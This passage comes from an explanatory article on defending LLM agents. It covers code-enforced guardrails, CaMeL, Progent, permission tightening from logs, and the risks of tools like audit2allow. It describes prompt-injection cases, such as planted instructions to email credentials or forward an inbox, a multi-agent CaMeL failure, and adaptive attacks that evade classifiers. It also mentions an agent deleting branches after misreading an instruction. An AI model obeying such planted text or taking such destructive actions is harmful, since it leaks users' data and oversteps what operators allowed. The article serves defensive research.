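Hong and colleagues then examined three benchmarks for agents with a narrow job: τ²-Bench (handling airline bookings), CAR-bench (assisting a driver), and MedAgentBench (working with medical records). The first two came with written policies. For the third, language models wrote one, partly from an analysis of possible hazards. After removing sentences that weren't rules for the agent, the researchers judged that code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126 requirements, or 74%. They call these code-based checks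 symbolic guardrails.

Nearly all of these needed only simple checks. For example, before the airline agent cancels a ticket, the program can verify that the ticket belongs to the customer and that the flight hasn't left. Five requirements needed something more complex, such as tracking where data goes. The share was 94% for the car and 82% for the airline, but only 60% for medical records. The medical figure is the weakest evidence about real practice, because no hospital wrote that policy.

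Hong and colleagues also measured how often agents broke the enforceable rules when they had the rules only as written instructions. The checks ran but just recorded violations, which raised a difficulty. To check who owns a ticket, the guarded version of the cancellation tool also asks for the customer's identity, and adding that question could change the agent's behaviour. They therefore used a replay:

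1. When the agent called the original tool, the system paused and returned to the moment before the call.
2. It showed the agent the guarded version and let it choose again.
3. If the agent made the same call and supplied the missing detail, the system checked the rule.
4. The task then continued from the original call, as if the replay had not happened.

If the agent couldn't supply the detail, the run counted as unsafe. If it still made a different call after up to five retries, the result was "unknown".

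| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke a rule, without enforcement | Tasks completed, without enforcement | Tasks completed, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With enforcement, the program rejected every call that would have broken these rules, so no run could break them. This result follows from the design and doesn't cover the requirements that code can't check. Without enforcement, when the simulated user tried to get the medical agent to break a rule, the agent did so in 62% of runs.

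The completion figures are more surprising, since people often object that guardrails stop useful work. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent completed more tasks because rejected calls came with an explanation, which let it correct mistakes that would otherwise have led to a wrong result. The gains for the car and the medical records are too large to be chance, but the airline gains aren't. The medical gain also depends on the comparison. The agent completed 64% of tasks with the benchmark's original, more general tools, and the difference between that and 67% could easily be chance. The results are good evidence that simple checks don't harm a specialised agent's work, and weaker evidence that they improve it.

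### Fixing permissions before the agent reads anything

An airline can write its rules in advance because its agent does one job. A general assistant needs different permissions for each task, so two systems derive them from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL splits the agent into two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order. The other reads untrusted text, for example to summarise it, but has no access to tools. If a web page contains an instruction to email the credentials, the instruction may end up in a summary, but it can't add an email step to the program. CaMeL also tracks the source of each piece of data, so an operator can forbid sending private data to people who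 aren't entitled to read it.

This protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants, and hid in the applicant database an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. Their corrected version passes untrusted data through a separate channel. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the corrected version. The corrected version completed somewhat fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

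Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, keeps the ordinary agent and checks each tool call against a list of permissions. It blocks any call that the list doesn't allow. A language model writes the first list from the user's request and can propose changes as the task goes on. If A(P) is the set of calls that list P allows, Progent accepts a new list P′ automatically only when

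A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks that the new list allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any change that fails this check needs approval.

For example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first list of permissions allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to Slack, so somebody must approve permission to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, Progent restricts posting to that name without asking for approval. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, sending email would require a new permission, which the approver can refuse.

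Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo's simulated workplaces and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, while agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% measures how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the lists, not what the approval step adds. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

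Progent also withstood attackers who adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite planted instructions after seeing which ones worked. Five defences, including Progent, had stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini. The rewritten attacks got past all of them except Progent. A classifier trained to detect planted instructions, for example, missed none of the fixed attacks but 28% of the rewritten ones.

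### Where permissions are not enough

Permission rules require somebody to know the policy in advance. In the review by Hong and colleagues, 5 of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents stated checkable rules for the agent as a whole, but none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did. A coding agent with a command line can do almost anything on the machine, so nobody can list every safe command. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and warns that hostile text could cause an update to loosen those policies. The approval step prevents this only if the approver notices the change.

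Vague requests make it harder to derive a policy. Ma and colleagues found that attacks were much more successful when the user left the choice of action to the content, as in "do what this email says". Such requests can be legitimate, as with the email from Alice, but her to-do list and the stranger's instruction both arrive as text in the user's mail, so the system can't separate them by source alone.

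Some harms also consist entirely of permitted steps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, planted instructions can still leak data in a plausible message. CaMeL's tracking can stop this, but only if the operator has specified which data is private and who may read it. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope an attack that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product, because the agent uses only the permissions the purchase requires. Anthropic's agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction might have had a good reason to delete a different branch. A permission rule can't detect that misunderstanding, and it can prevent the deletion only if it bars the agent from deleting branches at all.

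Tight limits can also stop useful work. Under one airline rule, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably judge what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that an operator could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that perfectly, but it would fail a customer who asks for "my money back". Where a mistake costs a small refund, it is probably better to let a language model judge the request and accept some errors.

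### Finding unused permissions in the log

Incident logs are still useful to an operator who relies on permissions, because they record which permission each harm required. If the agent opened the `settings` folder only once in three months, and leaked the credentials that time, the operator can remove access with little effect on the agent's normal work. The operator also doesn't have to decide how general a rule drawn from a failure should be, because removing access doesn't require predicting how the next attack will be disguised.

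Operators can use logs of ordinary work to find more permissions to remove. Suppose an agent has 40 tools and used only 12 of them in 1,000 tasks. Removing the other 28 would not have affected any of those tasks. If the agent sent email only to colleagues, the operator can also limit its recipients to colleagues.

A permission that the agent never used may still be necessary. If one task in 500 needs a certain tool, the chance that the tool doesn't appear in 1,000 tasks is

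0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%

Three months of logs would also miss an export that auditors request every spring. An operator can first log what the tighter limits would have blocked, as Hong and colleagues did with their checks.

Adding permissions from a log is much more dangerous, as the Linux tool audit2allow illustrates. SELinux, a security system for Linux, blocks any access its policy doesn't allow and logs each denial. Audit2allow reads the denials and writes rules that would have allowed them. If a web server can't open a folder it needs, an administrator can run audit2allow, load the new rules and have the server working within minutes.

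The trouble is that SELinux also logs a denial when it stops an attack. Suppose an intruder takes over the web server and tries to read a file in a user's home folder. From that denial, audit2allow would write a rule like this:

`allow httpd_t user_home_t:file read;`

This permits the access that SELinux had just blocked. Because SELinux rules apply to labels and not to single files, SELinux would now also let the web server read any other file with the home-folder label.

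An agent's operator could make the same mistake. If a planted instruction makes the agent try to open `settings` and upload it to an outside site, the harness blocks and logs both attempts. A program that turned denials into permissions would then approve both steps of the attack. An attacker could repeat the attempts to make the permissions look frequently needed.

Having a person approve each addition helps if additions are rare. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were additions that needed approval. But people who see many requests become careless, as Anthropic's testers did when they let most of the dangerous commands through. Each request should therefore show the task that led to the denial and any outside text the agent had read before the denial.

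Letting a program remove permissions is safer than letting it grant them. If the program removes a permission the agent needs, the agent's next attempt to use it produces a denial that somebody can investigate. A permission granted by mistake produces no denial, so people may not notice it until an attacker has used it.
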